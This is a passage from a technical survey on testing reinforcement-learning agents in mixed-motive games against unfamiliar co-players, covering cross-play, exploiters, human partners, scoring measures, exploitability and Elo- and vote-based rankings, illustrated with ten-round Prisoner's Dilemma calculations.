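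Like hand-written strategies, trained bots each carry out a designer's idea of how a stranger might behave. Their variety is therefore limited to what a few designers, usually from a single laboratory, have imagined.

### Agents from separate training runs

Cross-play needs no designer to invent a behaviour. The tester trains several groups of agents separately and then pairs agents from different groups. If run A produced policies for the two seats of a game, π_A¹ and π_A², and run B did the same, their cross-play score is

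XP(A, B) = ½ × [J(π_A¹, π_B²) + J(π_B¹, π_A²)]

J is the expected return when the two policies play together. Averaging over the two seatings ensures that neither run benefits from a better seat. The tester compares the average cross-play score with the average self-play score, where each agent plays with its own training partner. A large gap means the agents rely on habits they formed with that partner.

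Most commonly, the runs differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They can also use different implementations of one algorithm, or different algorithms. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, formally define cross-play between seeds and between algorithms.

The two tests can give very different results. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, ran both in Hanabi, a card game with a top score of 25 in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning averaged 23.8 when paired with agents trained by the same method from other random seeds, but only 3.8 when paired with 40 agents from four ordinary self-play methods. Hui and colleagues point out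 that neither measure is complete, since even 40 self-play agents can't represent every possible stranger.

Most researchers run only the version with different seeds, because it takes the fewest resources. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether that is a reasonable shortcut. They trained agents to play Yokai, a cooperative card game, using 22 implementations of Other-Play, an algorithm that discourages agents from settling on arbitrary choices between equivalent options. The implementations differed in details such as the type of neural network, the learning-rate schedule and the initial weights. With 8 seeds each, this came to 176 training runs, each taking up to nine hours on a graphics processor.

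Wolski and colleagues discarded the half of the implementations that scored below 5 in self-play. Among the remaining 11, agents from different seeds of the same implementation averaged 4.89 together (95 percent confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). These averages are nearly the same, so for this algorithm and game, varying the seed was about as informative as varying the code.

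Wolski and colleagues also found that 3 of the 8 seeds in one implementation were noticeably weaker than the others. With fewer seeds, or if every seed had played every other, those three could have made the whole implementation look bad. The team therefore gave each seed only one partner when estimating margins of error.

The result doesn't carry over easily to mixed-motive games. Hanabi and Yokai give both players the same reward, so strangers may misunderstand each other, but neither gains by exploiting the other. In a mixed-motive game, one training run may produce cooperators and the next defectors, and two cooperative runs may learn different ideas of a fair division. Other-Play is also designed to make separately trained agents compatible, so we should perhaps expect a small gap between its implementations. All the partners in the study used the same algorithm, whereas Hui and colleagues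 found the large drop when the algorithm changed.

Separate runs don't guarantee variety either. The self-play agents that Lerer and Peysakhovich trained on their own points in the Prisoner's Dilemma mostly learned to defect, so a hundred seeds of that method would give the tester little more than a hundred copies of one defector. Ni and colleagues list several ways to widen a pool:

- save copies of the agents early, midway and late in training, to get partners of different skill
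- reward the pool for unpredictable behaviour
- add random extra rewards, so that each agent acquires its own bias

One measure of how varied a pool is divides the cross-play returns of two pairs of agents by their self-play returns. The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the pairs are. This works when all the agents want the same thing, but it fails in a social dilemma. In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, always cooperate and always defect earn 5 points together in either seating, while their self-play totals are 6 and 2. The measure gives 10/8, or 1.25, so these opposite policies look more alike than two identical ones, which score 1. For mixed-motive games, a tester should compare what the policies do, such as how often each cooperates after a defection.

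### Exploiters and opponents that keep learning

Fixed co-players reveal a weakness in the focal policy only if their behaviour happens to trigger it. An exploiter is an agent trained to search for weaknesses. The tester freezes the focal policy, treats it as part of the game and trains a new agent to maximise its own return against it.

The handshake agent from the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma shows what an exploiter adds. Against this agent, always cooperate earns 3 points, tit-for-tat 12 and always defect 14. From those three matches, a tester would conclude that the agent defects against nearly everyone. But the best response earns 30 by playing D and then C, which is the password, cooperating through round nine and defecting in round ten. An exploiter that found this policy by trial and error would reveal both the password and the agent's failure to guard against defection in the last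 round.

Leibo and colleagues instead trained each exploiter against the background bots, in the focal seats of a single test scenario, for up to a billion steps. Its score gives a rough upper bound on what an agent could earn there. The exploiter can also serve as a check on the bots, because if it does best by defecting, the scenario rewards defection.

The exploiters didn't always score highest. In some competitive games the bots were too strong to learn against from scratch, whereas agents in self-play start with weak opponents that improve along with them. In Commons Harvest and Clean Up, the exploiters failed because each pursued its own reward in games that require cooperation. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share their rewards might do better. An exploiter's failure to find a better strategy is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

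A frozen exploiter has finished learning before the test begins, but other opponents adapt during the match, as a human rival or a competitor's product might. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms for repeated games, including several that learn as they play. The study used a catalogue of 144 types of two-player, two-action game, and matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds.

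Generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection, and similar strategies with short memories did well in Prisoner's Dilemmas but not across the whole set of games. They were particularly weak in long matches because they don't adapt to their partner. S++ was the only algorithm among the best on all six of the study's measures at every match length. It keeps a set of expert strategies, drops those that seem unable to reach the payoff it currently aims for, and picks one of the rest.

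Learning opponents can reveal how an agent influences its partner. In the game of Chicken, where each player wants the other to back down, S++ taught one learning algorithm to accept the worse share. Against Bully, an algorithm that insists on the better share, S++ learned to back down. A fixed bot can't be taught to yield, so a test with only fixed bots would miss an agent that slowly pushes its partners into bad deals. However, Crandall and colleagues note that many machine-learning algorithms take thousands of rounds to form a cooperative relationship, if they ever do, so a slow learner in a short episode behaves much like a fixed player.

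### People

An agent that does well with other algorithms may not do well with people. When Crandall and colleagues paired S++ with people in four repeated games of at least 50 rounds each, the pairs reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30 percent of rounds. Pairs of people didn't cooperate consistently either. A test with human co-players should therefore include matches between humans, so that low cooperation isn't blamed on the algorithm alone.

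Crandall and colleagues then extended S++ to send and respond to cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. At the start of each round, players could choose messages from a fixed list. They tested the new version, S#, in three studies with 220 participants and 472 repeated games.

In the final study, 66 people played Chicken, a Prisoner's Dilemma and a turn-taking game through a computer interface that hid whether the partner was a person or S#. Without messages, two people didn't cooperate often, and neither did a person and S#. With messages, mutual cooperation doubled for both kinds of pair. Many participants couldn't tell S# from a human player.

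Pairs of S# agents still cooperated more than pairs of people. Many people broke off established cooperation, which nearly always lost them points, and a sizable share didn't keep all their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that human pairs would have done almost as well as pairs of S# if people had kept their word and stayed loyal. Such disloyalty and broken promises are hard to get from the other sources of co-players, since few designers would write a bot that breaks its promises and loses by doing so.

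Human tests are small and expensive, and the participants here were volunteers playing a few simple games. Hiding the partner's identity made the comparison fair, but the results don't show how people treat an agent they know is a machine. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) examines communication more closely, using Prisoner's Dilemmas with no fixed end. People play an AI agent with no messages, with one exchange before each match, or with an exchange before every round. The experiment also includes human partners in the version with repeated messages, which separates the effect of talking from the effect of talking to a machine.

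### Keeping the co-players held out

A co-player is a stranger only if neither the agents nor their developers have adapted to it. Leibo and colleagues compare background players to a computer-vision contest's test images, which nobody may use for training.

The rule is easy to break by accident. In the tournaments that Glynatsi and colleagues ran with fixed match lengths and no errors, an earlier project had trained 10 of the 15 best strategies against strategies from the same library that supplied their tournament opponents. Their success is still notable, because each tournament drew its entrants at random, but it is weaker evidence of how they would do against opponents from elsewhere.

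Developers can also adapt to a test without training on it, simply by choosing whatever scores well. The organisers of the 2023 Melting Pot competition tried to limit this by running it in three phases, as Trivedi and colleagues describe:

- During development, teams could study 22 public scenarios in detail and submit agents twice a day.
- In a ten-day practice phase, they received scores on 12 scenarios whose background players they couldn't inspect, and could adjust their agents.
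- For the final evaluation, each team picked up to three of its existing submissions, and the organisers ran them on all 51 hidden scenarios, with 80 episodes each.

Including the 12 practice scenarios among the final 51 weakened the test, because teams had already received feedback on nearly a quarter of it. The ranking also used the best of each team's three final scores, which slightly favours lucky submissions. A stricter evaluation would report scores on the other 39 scenarios separately and require each team to name a single entry in advance.

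It is safer to hold out whole families of co-players than individual ones, which may closely resemble the agents' training partners. The Hanabi results suggest that a new seed of a familiar algorithm is a poor substitute for a stranger. If the training partners came from one algorithm, the test should include agents from another, along with some hand-written or human players. A tester who accepts outside entries should also limit how many come from one team, or the pool may fill with allies, as it did in 2004.

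Once the scores or players in a held-out set are public, developers will design agents with them in mind, as the entrants in Axelrod's second tournament did. The tester can still use the old set to compare new agents with earlier ones, but needs new co-players to support new claims about cooperation with strangers.

### Choosing the mix

The last choice is how many co-players of each kind to include. Unconditional cooperators show whether the focal agents exploit co-players that won't retaliate, and exploitative players show whether the agents can protect themselves. Reciprocators show whether the agents can start cooperation and repair it after a slip. If the pool lacks one of these kinds, the test can't reveal the corresponding fault.

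No weighting of the co-players is neutral, including an equal weight for every program. If a pool has ten versions of always defect and two reciprocators, equal weights make it mostly a test of self-defence. The tester should first set a weight for each kind of co-player and then divide it among the players of that kind.

The best justification for the weights is an estimate of whom the agents will actually meet. A car maker could observe how often drivers on real roads yield, push in or return a favour. If nobody has such data, the tester can report the result for each kind separately and calculate how large a share of exploitative players would reverse the ranking of two agents. If the trusting agent is ahead by a points among cooperators, and the guarded agent is ahead by b points among exploiters, the ranking flips when the share of exploiters passes

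p = a / (a + b)

In Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coins experiment, pure cooperators scored 5 points more than amTFT in self-play, but amTFT lost 42 points fewer against a selfish partner. The two do equally well on average when 5/47 of partners, or about 11 percent, are selfish. A tester who expects more selfish partners than that can defend preferring amTFT without knowing the exact share. But the calculation assumes each agent's cooperative partners are copies of itself, and amTFT might do worse with cooperative strangers, which would raise the threshold.

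The tester should fix the weight given to each co-player before seeing any scores, then recompute the ranking with each co-player left out in turn. Axelrod's first tournament fails this check, because Tideman and Chieruzzi's program wins if Graaskamp's is left out, and Nydegger's wins if Downing's is left out.

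## Scoring how agents treat strangers and are treated by them

Each match yields two numbers, the focal player's return and the background player's. Leibo and colleagues make the focal return their main score because it is easy to interpret and works in every type of game. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the total for all players does not, because it is always zero in a game of pure conflict. But the focal return doesn't measure how the background players fared, and its average depends heavily on who they were.

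### A small test with three co-players

The four policies from the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma can each play against always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat. Each match score below lists the focal player's points first, then the co-player's.

| Focal policy | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat | Mean focal return | Mean background return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
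| Always cooperate | 30 / 30 | 0 / 50 | 30 / 30 | 20 | 36.7 |
| Always defect | 50 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 14 / 9 | 24.7 | 6.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 / 30 | 9 / 14 | 30 / 30 | 23 | 24.7 |
| Handshake | 48 / 3 | 9 / 14 | 17 / 12 | 24.7 | 9.7 |

Against tit-for-tat, the handshake agent opens with a defection and earns 5, then cooperates just as tit-for-tat retaliates, and earns 0. Tit-for-tat's first two moves, C and D, don't match the password, so the agent defects from round three on. It earns 5 in round three, because tit-for-tat copies the agent's cooperation from round two, and 1 in each of the last seven rounds.

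Always defect and the handshake agent tie for the highest mean focal return, and tit-for-tat comes third. The first two lead because they score 50 and 48 points, respectively, against always cooperate, while tit-for-tat scores 30.

If a second tit-for-tat player replaces the unconditional cooperator, the mean focal returns become 20 for always cooperate, 12.7 for always defect, 23 for tit-for-tat and 14.3 for the handshake agent. Tit-for-tat now has the highest return and always defect the lowest, though none of the four agents has changed.

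Changing the pool by less than one whole player can reverse the ranking. Suppose always defect keeps its third of the pool, and the tester varies how the rest splits between always cooperate and tit-for-tat. As a focal policy, always defect then beats tit-for-tat whenever always cooperate makes up more than 31/108 of the pool, or about 29 percent. In the original pool, always cooperate makes up 33 percent.

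The background returns are steadier. After the swap they are 36.7, 9.3, 24.7 and 12.7, which puts the four policies in the same order as before. But a high background return doesn't by itself show that an agent is good. The always-cooperate policy scores highest partly because it gives a defector 50 points.

### What the co-players get

Leibo and colleagues suggest background return as a secondary measure, since the effect on the background players may hint at the effect on people. They add an index of how evenly the background players' returns are spread:

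Q = 1 − (Σ_i Σ_j |r_i⁺ − r_j⁺|) / (2m × Σ_i r_i⁺)

Here m is the number of background players, and r_i⁺ is player i's return, or zero if the return is negative. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, so Q is 1 when all the background players earn the same. If four players earn 20, 20, 20 and 0, Q is 0.75. When one player gets everything, the formula gives 1/m, or 0.25 with four players, although Leibo and colleagues describe Q as 0 in that case.

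The index can't replace the background return, because it ignores how much there is to share. In the ten-round public-goods game, a visitor gains 4 points by free-riding on four hosts who always contribute, while each host earns 14 points instead of 20. The hosts lose 24 points in total, yet Q is 1 whether or not the visitor free-rides. The index also counts negative returns as zero, so it treats a Coins player who lost 56 points the same as one who broke even.

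In the Melting Pot experiments, agents trained on a shared reward usually raised the background return without making it less equal. In Chicken, however, the background players earned much more in total but slightly less equally, probably because not all of them found a prosocial agent to pair up with or exploit. Leibo and colleagues left out resident scenarios, which have few background players to compare, and games of pure conflict, where the focal players gain only what the others lose.

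### Three measures that need no mix

Lerer and Peysakhovich match each policy with a few fixed partners and don't average the results across partners, so they don't have to choose how to weight co-players. They write S_1(X, Y) and S_2(X, Y) for the average returns of the first and second player when policy X meets policy Y. C and D are the cooperative and defecting policies.

SelfMatch(X) = S_1(X, X)

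Safety(X) = S_1(X, D) − S_1(D, D)

IncentC(X) = S_2(X, C) − S_2(X, D)

SelfMatch is the familiar self-play score. Safety compares what X earns against a defector with what a defector would earn there, so a large negative number means that defectors can exploit X. IncentC looks at the match from the partner's side: it is positive if someone who meets X does better by always cooperating than by always defecting. For the four policies, over ten rounds, the measures come to:

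| Policy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | −10 | −20 |
| Always defect | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | −1 | 16 |
| Handshake | 28 | −1 | −11 |

The four agents' scores differ clearly, and no choice of weights changes them. Always cooperate fails on Safety, and always defect fails on SelfMatch. The handshake agent scores almost the same as tit-for-tat in every column but the last, where a cooperative stranger earns 3 points against it and a defector earns 14. Tit-for-tat is the only one of the four against which a stranger earns more by cooperating than by defecting.

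In a game without moves labelled C and D, the tester has to produce the two reference policies, and the scores depend on how good those policies are. In Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich used their pure cooperators as C and their selfish agents as D. The pure cooperators scored 68, −58 and −41 on the three measures, and the selfish agents scored 2, 0 and −58. Only amTFT had a positive IncentC, at 33. It is a version of tit-for-tat for complex games, and the measures were designed to assess it.

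The measures also miss some differences between reciprocators. Grim defect, which never resumes cooperation after a defection, scores 30, −1 and 16, exactly like tit-for-tat. To tell them apart, the tester needs a partner that defects and then resumes cooperating, such as one that defects only in the third round. Tit-for-tat retaliates once, and both players finish with 29 points. Grim defect keeps defecting and earns 41 points to the partner's 11. Because grim defect gets the higher focal return, the tester has to look at the background return to see its fault.

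*Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single partner with a group in games with more than two players. Its version of Safety puts one agent among defectors. Its version of IncentC puts a lone cooperator, then a lone defector, among copies of the agent, and subtracts the defector's payoff from the cooperator's. In the ten-round public-goods game, strict reciprocators get an IncentC of 17.6 (20 − 2.4). Tolerant reciprocators get −4 (20 − 24), the same as players who always contribute.

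Le Gléau and colleagues also show why the measures should be used together. In a four-player coin game, naive cooperators and selfish agents had similar IncentC scores (−17.8 ± 8.4 and −15.7 ± 2.4) but very different Safety scores (−15.2 and 0.3).

### Optimal, compatible and safe

These measures have older relatives. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, set three requirements for an agent that learns while it plays a repeated two-player game:

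- **Targeted optimality:** against any opponent from a class chosen in advance, the agent's average payoff approaches that of the best response to this opponent.
- **Compatibility:** against a copy of itself, the agent earns at least as much as it would in some equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
- **Safety:** against anyone at all, it earns at least the security value, the most a player can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does.

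The agent must come within ε of each target with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of rounds this takes can grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of outcomes in the game and the largest difference between payoffs.

Safety here differs slightly from what Lerer and Peysakhovich measure. The two measures agree in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who always defects guarantees itself 1 point a round, which is also the payoff for mutual defection. They differ in Chicken. With Powers and Shoham's payoffs, two players who both dare get 0, while a player who yields always gets at least 1. If D is the policy that always dares, an agent that always dares scores 0 on Lerer and Peysakhovich's formula because it does as well against D as D would, even though its payoff is below the security value.

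Which strategies meet the criteria depends on the target class. Powers and Shoham's first algorithm targets stationary opponents, who draw their move from the same distribution in every round regardless of earlier moves. The best response to any such opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect every time. If compatibility refers to equilibria of the single round, always defecting meets all three criteria. It no longer does once the class includes tit-for-tat, because steady cooperation against tit-for-tat earns 3 points a round and steady defection earns little more than 1.

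Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, therefore extend the class to opponents whose moves depend on the last few rounds. They find a limit that matters for any zero-shot test. Suppose the opponent either always cooperates or is a grim player, which cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever. The best response to the first is to defect throughout, while the best long-run response to the grim player is to cooperate. The agent has to defect at least once to find out which one it faces, and if the opponent is grim, the chance of cooperation is gone. No learner can do as well against both as an agent that knew the opponent beforehand.

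Powers and Shoham suggest that the tester either exclude such opponents or lower the target to the best average payoff still available after an arbitrary series of opening moves. A tester who does neither will mark agents down for not knowing an opponent's strategy in advance.

### Putting scenarios on one scale

A return of 14 may be excellent in one scenario and poor in another. To average over scenarios, Leibo and colleagues use min-max normalization:

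score = (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

R is the agent's focal return in the scenario, and R_low and R_high are the lowest and highest returns that any agent achieved there. The lowest usually comes from an agent that moves at random, which then scores 0, and the highest from the scenario's exploiter, which then scores 1.

The exploiter is a poor upper bound in games that reward cooperation, because it trains only on its own reward. In the public-goods scenario with four focal players and one free rider, selfish exploiters would most likely learn to stop contributing and end with 0 points each. A random agent that contributes half the time would earn 7 on average, and four steady contributors earn 14. The exploiters, meant to set the upper bound, would then have the lowest score of the three, and random play would get a respectable normalized score of 0.5.

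Agapiou and colleagues list scenarios where the exploiter did no better than the random agent, including one in Clean Up and one in the closed version of Commons Harvest. If no other agent finds a good strategy either, the best agent still scores 1, which makes the results look better than they are.

Using the random agent's score as the floor can also make normalized scores misleading. In one set of cooking scenarios, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of competent background players, while the trained agents interfered with them. In Coins, the random agent did so badly that every other agent's normalized score looked good. Suppose the random agent scores −200 in a scenario where a coin-grabbing agent scores 0 and a cooperator would score 60. The coin-grabber's normalized score is 200/260, or 0.77. Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and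 found that none of the methods they tested had learned to cooperate in Coins, despite the strong scores.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* rescales each score by the theoretical minimum and maximum set by the scenario's rules. The average agent in the Concordia contest got 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. These limits don't depend on which other agents took part, but they ignore how much an agent could earn against its particular co-players. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where scores run from 0 to 50, tit-for-tat's 9 points against always defect become 0.18, though no policy can earn more than 10 against that opponent.

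*ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing coordination with strangers, trains an approximate best response to each partner and scores the agent by how close it comes to that response, a measure called Best Response Proximity. The measure makes sense when the players share a goal. In a social dilemma, though, the best response to a naive cooperator is to exploit it, so an agent can get a full score only by exploiting naive partners.

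The best possible returns are 50 against always cooperate, 10 against always defect and 32 against tit-for-tat. If the tester divides each policy's returns by these, tit-for-tat scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.94, and always defect scores 1, 1 and 0.44, so both average 0.81.

### How much a trained opponent can gain

So far the scores have depended on co-players whom the tester picked. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which profit from those opponents' quirks while remaining easy to exploit themselves. The usual remedy is to measure exploitability:

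e(π) = (1/N) × Σ_i [max u_i(π'_i, π_−i) − u_i(π)]

Here π is the list of the N players' policies, π_−i is the list without player i's policy, and u_i is player i's expected payoff. The maximum is over every policy π'_i available to player i. Each bracket is therefore what player i would gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their policies. The measure is zero exactly when π is a Nash equilibrium.

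In a game of pure conflict between two players, whatever the best response gains, the agent loses. In a mixed-motive game the two amounts can differ, so a tester should record both:

| Policy | Return with a copy of itself | Return of the best response to it | Its own return against that best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 32 | 27 |
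| Handshake | 28 | 30 | 25 |

A best response to always cooperate gains 20 points, and always cooperate loses 30. A best response to tit-for-tat or the handshake agent gains 2 points, and the agent loses 3, all in the last round. Always defect loses nothing to a best response, so its exploitability is zero, the best possible score. Low exploitability therefore shows that an agent is hard to take advantage of, but not whether it cooperates.

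An agent that is hard to exploit doesn't necessarily play well. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), a study of a seven-player strategy game, points out that a group of agents could make exploitation hard by all following prearranged moves and uniting against anyone who departs from them. A handshake protects its users in much the same way, and it shuts out friendly strangers along with hostile ones.

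The ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma is small enough to work out a best response by hand, but larger games are not. For these, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, train an approximate best response with search and reinforcement learning. In small games, their exploitability estimates converged to the exact value. In large games, the method learned to exploit even an AlphaZero-style agent, a strong self-play program.

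Training an opponent to exploit an agent is often easier than training the agent itself was. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which tests an agent called Solly at the bluffing game Liar's Poker, explains that only one player is learning when the agent's policy is frozen, and a compact network is enough. The experimenters trained a separate opponent for each position at the table. In the three-player game, one learner faced two frozen copies of Solly.

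A trained opponent may miss the best strategy, so its gain is only a lower bound on what could be gained, but a high gain is still good evidence of a flaw in the agent it plays against. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) notes this limit and reports that an exploiter scored at least 42 percent against six copies of a network trained to imitate the study's main agent. An equal share among seven players would be about 14 percent.

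In a social dilemma, it also helps to look at what an opponent learns when it trains against the agent. Lerer and Peysakhovich held one Coins player fixed and trained a selfish learner against it. Learners facing a pure cooperator learned to take its coins, while those facing amTFT learned to cooperate, and both players ended up with more. Learners facing a selfish agent also learned to grab coins, but much more slowly, because the experienced agent usually got to the coins first. If training had stopped early, a tester could have mistaken the learner's slow progress for strength in the selfish agent.

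### Elo and voting

To rank many agents at once, researchers commonly use Elo ratings, which chess players also use. As *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) sets it out, each player i has a rating θ_i, and the predicted probability that i beats j is

p_ij = 1 / (1 + 10^((θ_j − θ_i)/400))

A rating system based on wins and losses fits a mixed-motive game badly. If the higher score in a match counts as a win, tit-for-tat never wins. It ties with always cooperate and with its copy, and it loses to always defect by 9 to 14. Always defect never loses, so it would get a higher rating than tit-for-tat in both pools, including the one where it earns the fewest points.

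Elo has other known faults. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that adding copies of similar agents can overturn the rankings. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) adds that Elo can rank another agent above a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every rival in a head-to-head majority vote. Suppose A wins 51 of 100 games against B and 51 of 100 against C, while B wins 90 of 100 against C. A beats both rivals, but Elo ranks B first because B has 139 wins to A's 102.

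*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* proposes treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents by their results, then combining the ballots with an established voting rule. Some rules are unaffected by copied agents, and some always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. Because a ballot uses only the order of the scores, a scenario with large payoffs counts no more than any other.

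Ranking agents by vote still makes the result depend on the mix of co-players, because the co-players are the voters. In the first pool, always defect earns more than each rival against two of the three co-players, so it is the Condorcet winner. If a second tit-for-tat player replaces the unconditional cooperator, tit-for-tat wins instead. Voting rules that guard against copied candidates don't protect against a tester who adds another voter of the same kind.

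The organisers of the Concordia contest ranked the same 26 agents in several ways. in2ai_megamind came first under Elo and beat all 25 others under Copeland's method, which counts pairwise majority wins. The order below it varied by method. For example, taehun_cgcal was fourth under Elo, second under Copeland and eighth under Ranked Pairs, a rule that accepts the clearest pairwise results first. It trailed the leader by 24 Elo points, so under the Elo formula the leader would beat it about 53 percent of the time.

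The organisers then had the five best entries and a baseline agent play one another. This time taehun_cgcal came first and in2ai_megamind last, 128 points behind. Elo, Copeland, Ranked Pairs and a lottery-based voting rule all gave the same top three for this final. In this contest, changing the co-players affected the top rankings more than changing the ranking method did.

### The least a report should contain

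If a tester publishes only a single average or rating, readers can't undo any of these choices. With results for each scenario, they can apply their own weights and see when an agent leads because of one gullible co-player. A single rating can also combine different kinds of game. Leibo and colleagues calculated separate Elo ratings for competitive games and for the rest, and found that their three training algorithms did about equally well in mixed-motive games, while one was stronger in competitive games.

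Results should come from several separate training runs. Playing more episodes with the same trained agents measures those agents more precisely, but doesn't show what the method would produce if trained again. Leibo and colleagues trained each method once per game, and the agents from each run had learned together, so they don't count as independent evidence. Agapiou and colleagues used three runs and plotted the mean and standard deviation for every scenario.

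Three runs are still few. If the scores of separate runs are roughly normal with standard deviation s, the 95 percent interval for their mean is about ±2.5s with three runs and ±0.8s with eight. The report should also define its ±, since a standard error shrinks with more data and a standard deviation doesn't.

*ZSC-Eval* recommends reporting the 95 percent interval together with the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the scores. This is particularly useful in a social dilemma, where runs can split between cooperation and defection. If three runs score 30 points and three score 10, no run is near the mean of 20. With only six runs, a tester can report every score.

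Results should list the background return next to each focal return, in the game's own points. Leibo and colleagues normalize the two separately, which makes agents easier to compare but hides whether the focal players gained more than the others lost. The tester can also rerun each scenario with another background player in place of each focal agent. The difference in the original background players' returns between the two runs estimates how much the focal agents helped or hurt them.

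## When the test reveals naive cooperation or plain defection

Developers usually train agents for mixed-motive games to raise either their own return or the group's. Agents trained on their own return tend to become defectors, and agents trained on the group's return tend to become naive cooperators. Neither method by itself teaches an agent to treat cooperators and defectors differently.

### Two gradients

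In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a policy is a single number p, the probability of cooperating. If the co-player cooperates with probability q, the agent's expected score is

u(p, q) = 3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq

An independent learner controls only p. Its gradient, the rate at which its score changes as p rises, is

∂u/∂p = −1 − q

This is negative for every q, so the learner cooperates less and less. The incentive to defect is strongest when the partner always cooperates (−2) and weakest when the partner always defects (−1).

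Now suppose that a developer rates a policy by its score against itself. Then q equals p, and the score is

u(p, p) = −p² + 3p + 1

The slope of this curve is 3 − 2p, which is at least 1 for any probability p. So the score is highest at p = 1, where both seats earn 3 points.

If the policy cooperates a little more, it loses 1 + p points per unit of p in its own seat but gains 4 − p because the copy in the other seat also cooperates more. The slope is the gain minus the loss, whereas the independent learner's gradient contains only the loss. If both kinds of training start at p = 0.5 and move p by a tenth of the gradient at each step, p goes to 0.70, 0.86, 0.99 and 1 for the policy rated against itself, and to 0.35, 0.22, 0.09 and 0 for two independent learners.

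If training credits each move only with the points its own seat earns, the gain disappears even when one network plays both seats. The network then gets the gradient −1 − p from each seat and learns to defect. A shared reward, in which each agent receives the average of the two scores, restores the gain. Each agent's gradient is then 1.5 − q, which is positive for every q, whether or not the agents share a network.

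A single round gives an agent nothing to react to. In a repeated game it could learn to reciprocate, and cooperating could pay an independent learner if its partner responds. Say that one more cooperative move raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by r, and that the partner looks no further back. The move costs 1 + q now and brings r(4 − p) a round later, so with a discount factor γ it pays if

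γr(4 − p) > 1 + q

When both players cooperate half the time, γr has to exceed 0.43 for cooperation to be worthwhile. Against a fixed tit-for-tat player, r is 1, so a learner that values the future enough does better by cooperating. But a newly initialised network hardly reacts to its partner's last move, so two such learners start with r close to zero and will probably drift into defection before either learns to reciprocate.

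Under a shared reward, retaliation lowers the average score, so it could help only by making the partner more cooperative later. But a partner trained on the same reward cooperates without it.

Experiments with selfish learners mostly agree with the calculation. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) cites a 1996 study by Sandholm and Crites in which such learners settled on mutual defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and a 2018 study with the same result for methods that follow the gradient directly. It also cites an exception, which is that Q-learning agents, which estimate the value of each move, can learn a strategy called Pavlov in self-play if their initial estimates are too optimistic. Pavlov repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 0 or 1. It can restore cooperation after a slip, but against an agent that always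 defects, it cooperates every other round and earns 5 points over ten rounds to the defector's 30.

### The 2021 experiments

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues tested both kinds of agent on the 21 substrates and roughly 85 scenarios of the original Melting Pot. They used three learning algorithms: A3C, a well-established general method; V-MPO, then among the best on single-agent benchmarks; and OPRE, designed for games with several agents. They also trained a prosocial variant of each, except in games of pure conflict. Every agent trained for a billion steps. The networks were tiny by today's standards, with two convolutional layers for processing images and a memory of 128 units.

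Two of the games show how little the training scores revealed. In Stag Hunt, players who both choose stag get 4 points each, a stag player who meets a hare player gets nothing, and a hare player always gets 2. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players score only if they choose the same composer. One gets 3 points for Bach and 2 for Stravinsky, and the other gets the reverse. Both games had eight players, who made their choice by collecting items before they met. The scores are focal returns in raw game points.

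| Game and co-players | Selfish A3C | Prosocial A3C | Selfish OPRE | Prosocial OPRE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, training partners | 29.8 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 41.6 | 1.2 |
| Stag Hunt, visiting stag players | 34.2 | 20.9 | 34.1 | 16.4 | 2.7 |
| Stag Hunt, visiting hare players | 28.6 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, training partners | 10.8 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 0.4 |
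| Bach or Stravinsky, visiting Bach players | 8.3 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

In training, the prosocial agents did about as well as the selfish ones, and prosocial OPRE did much better in Stag Hunt. Among strangers, the prosocial agents' scores dropped sharply, in some scenarios nearly to the level of random play.

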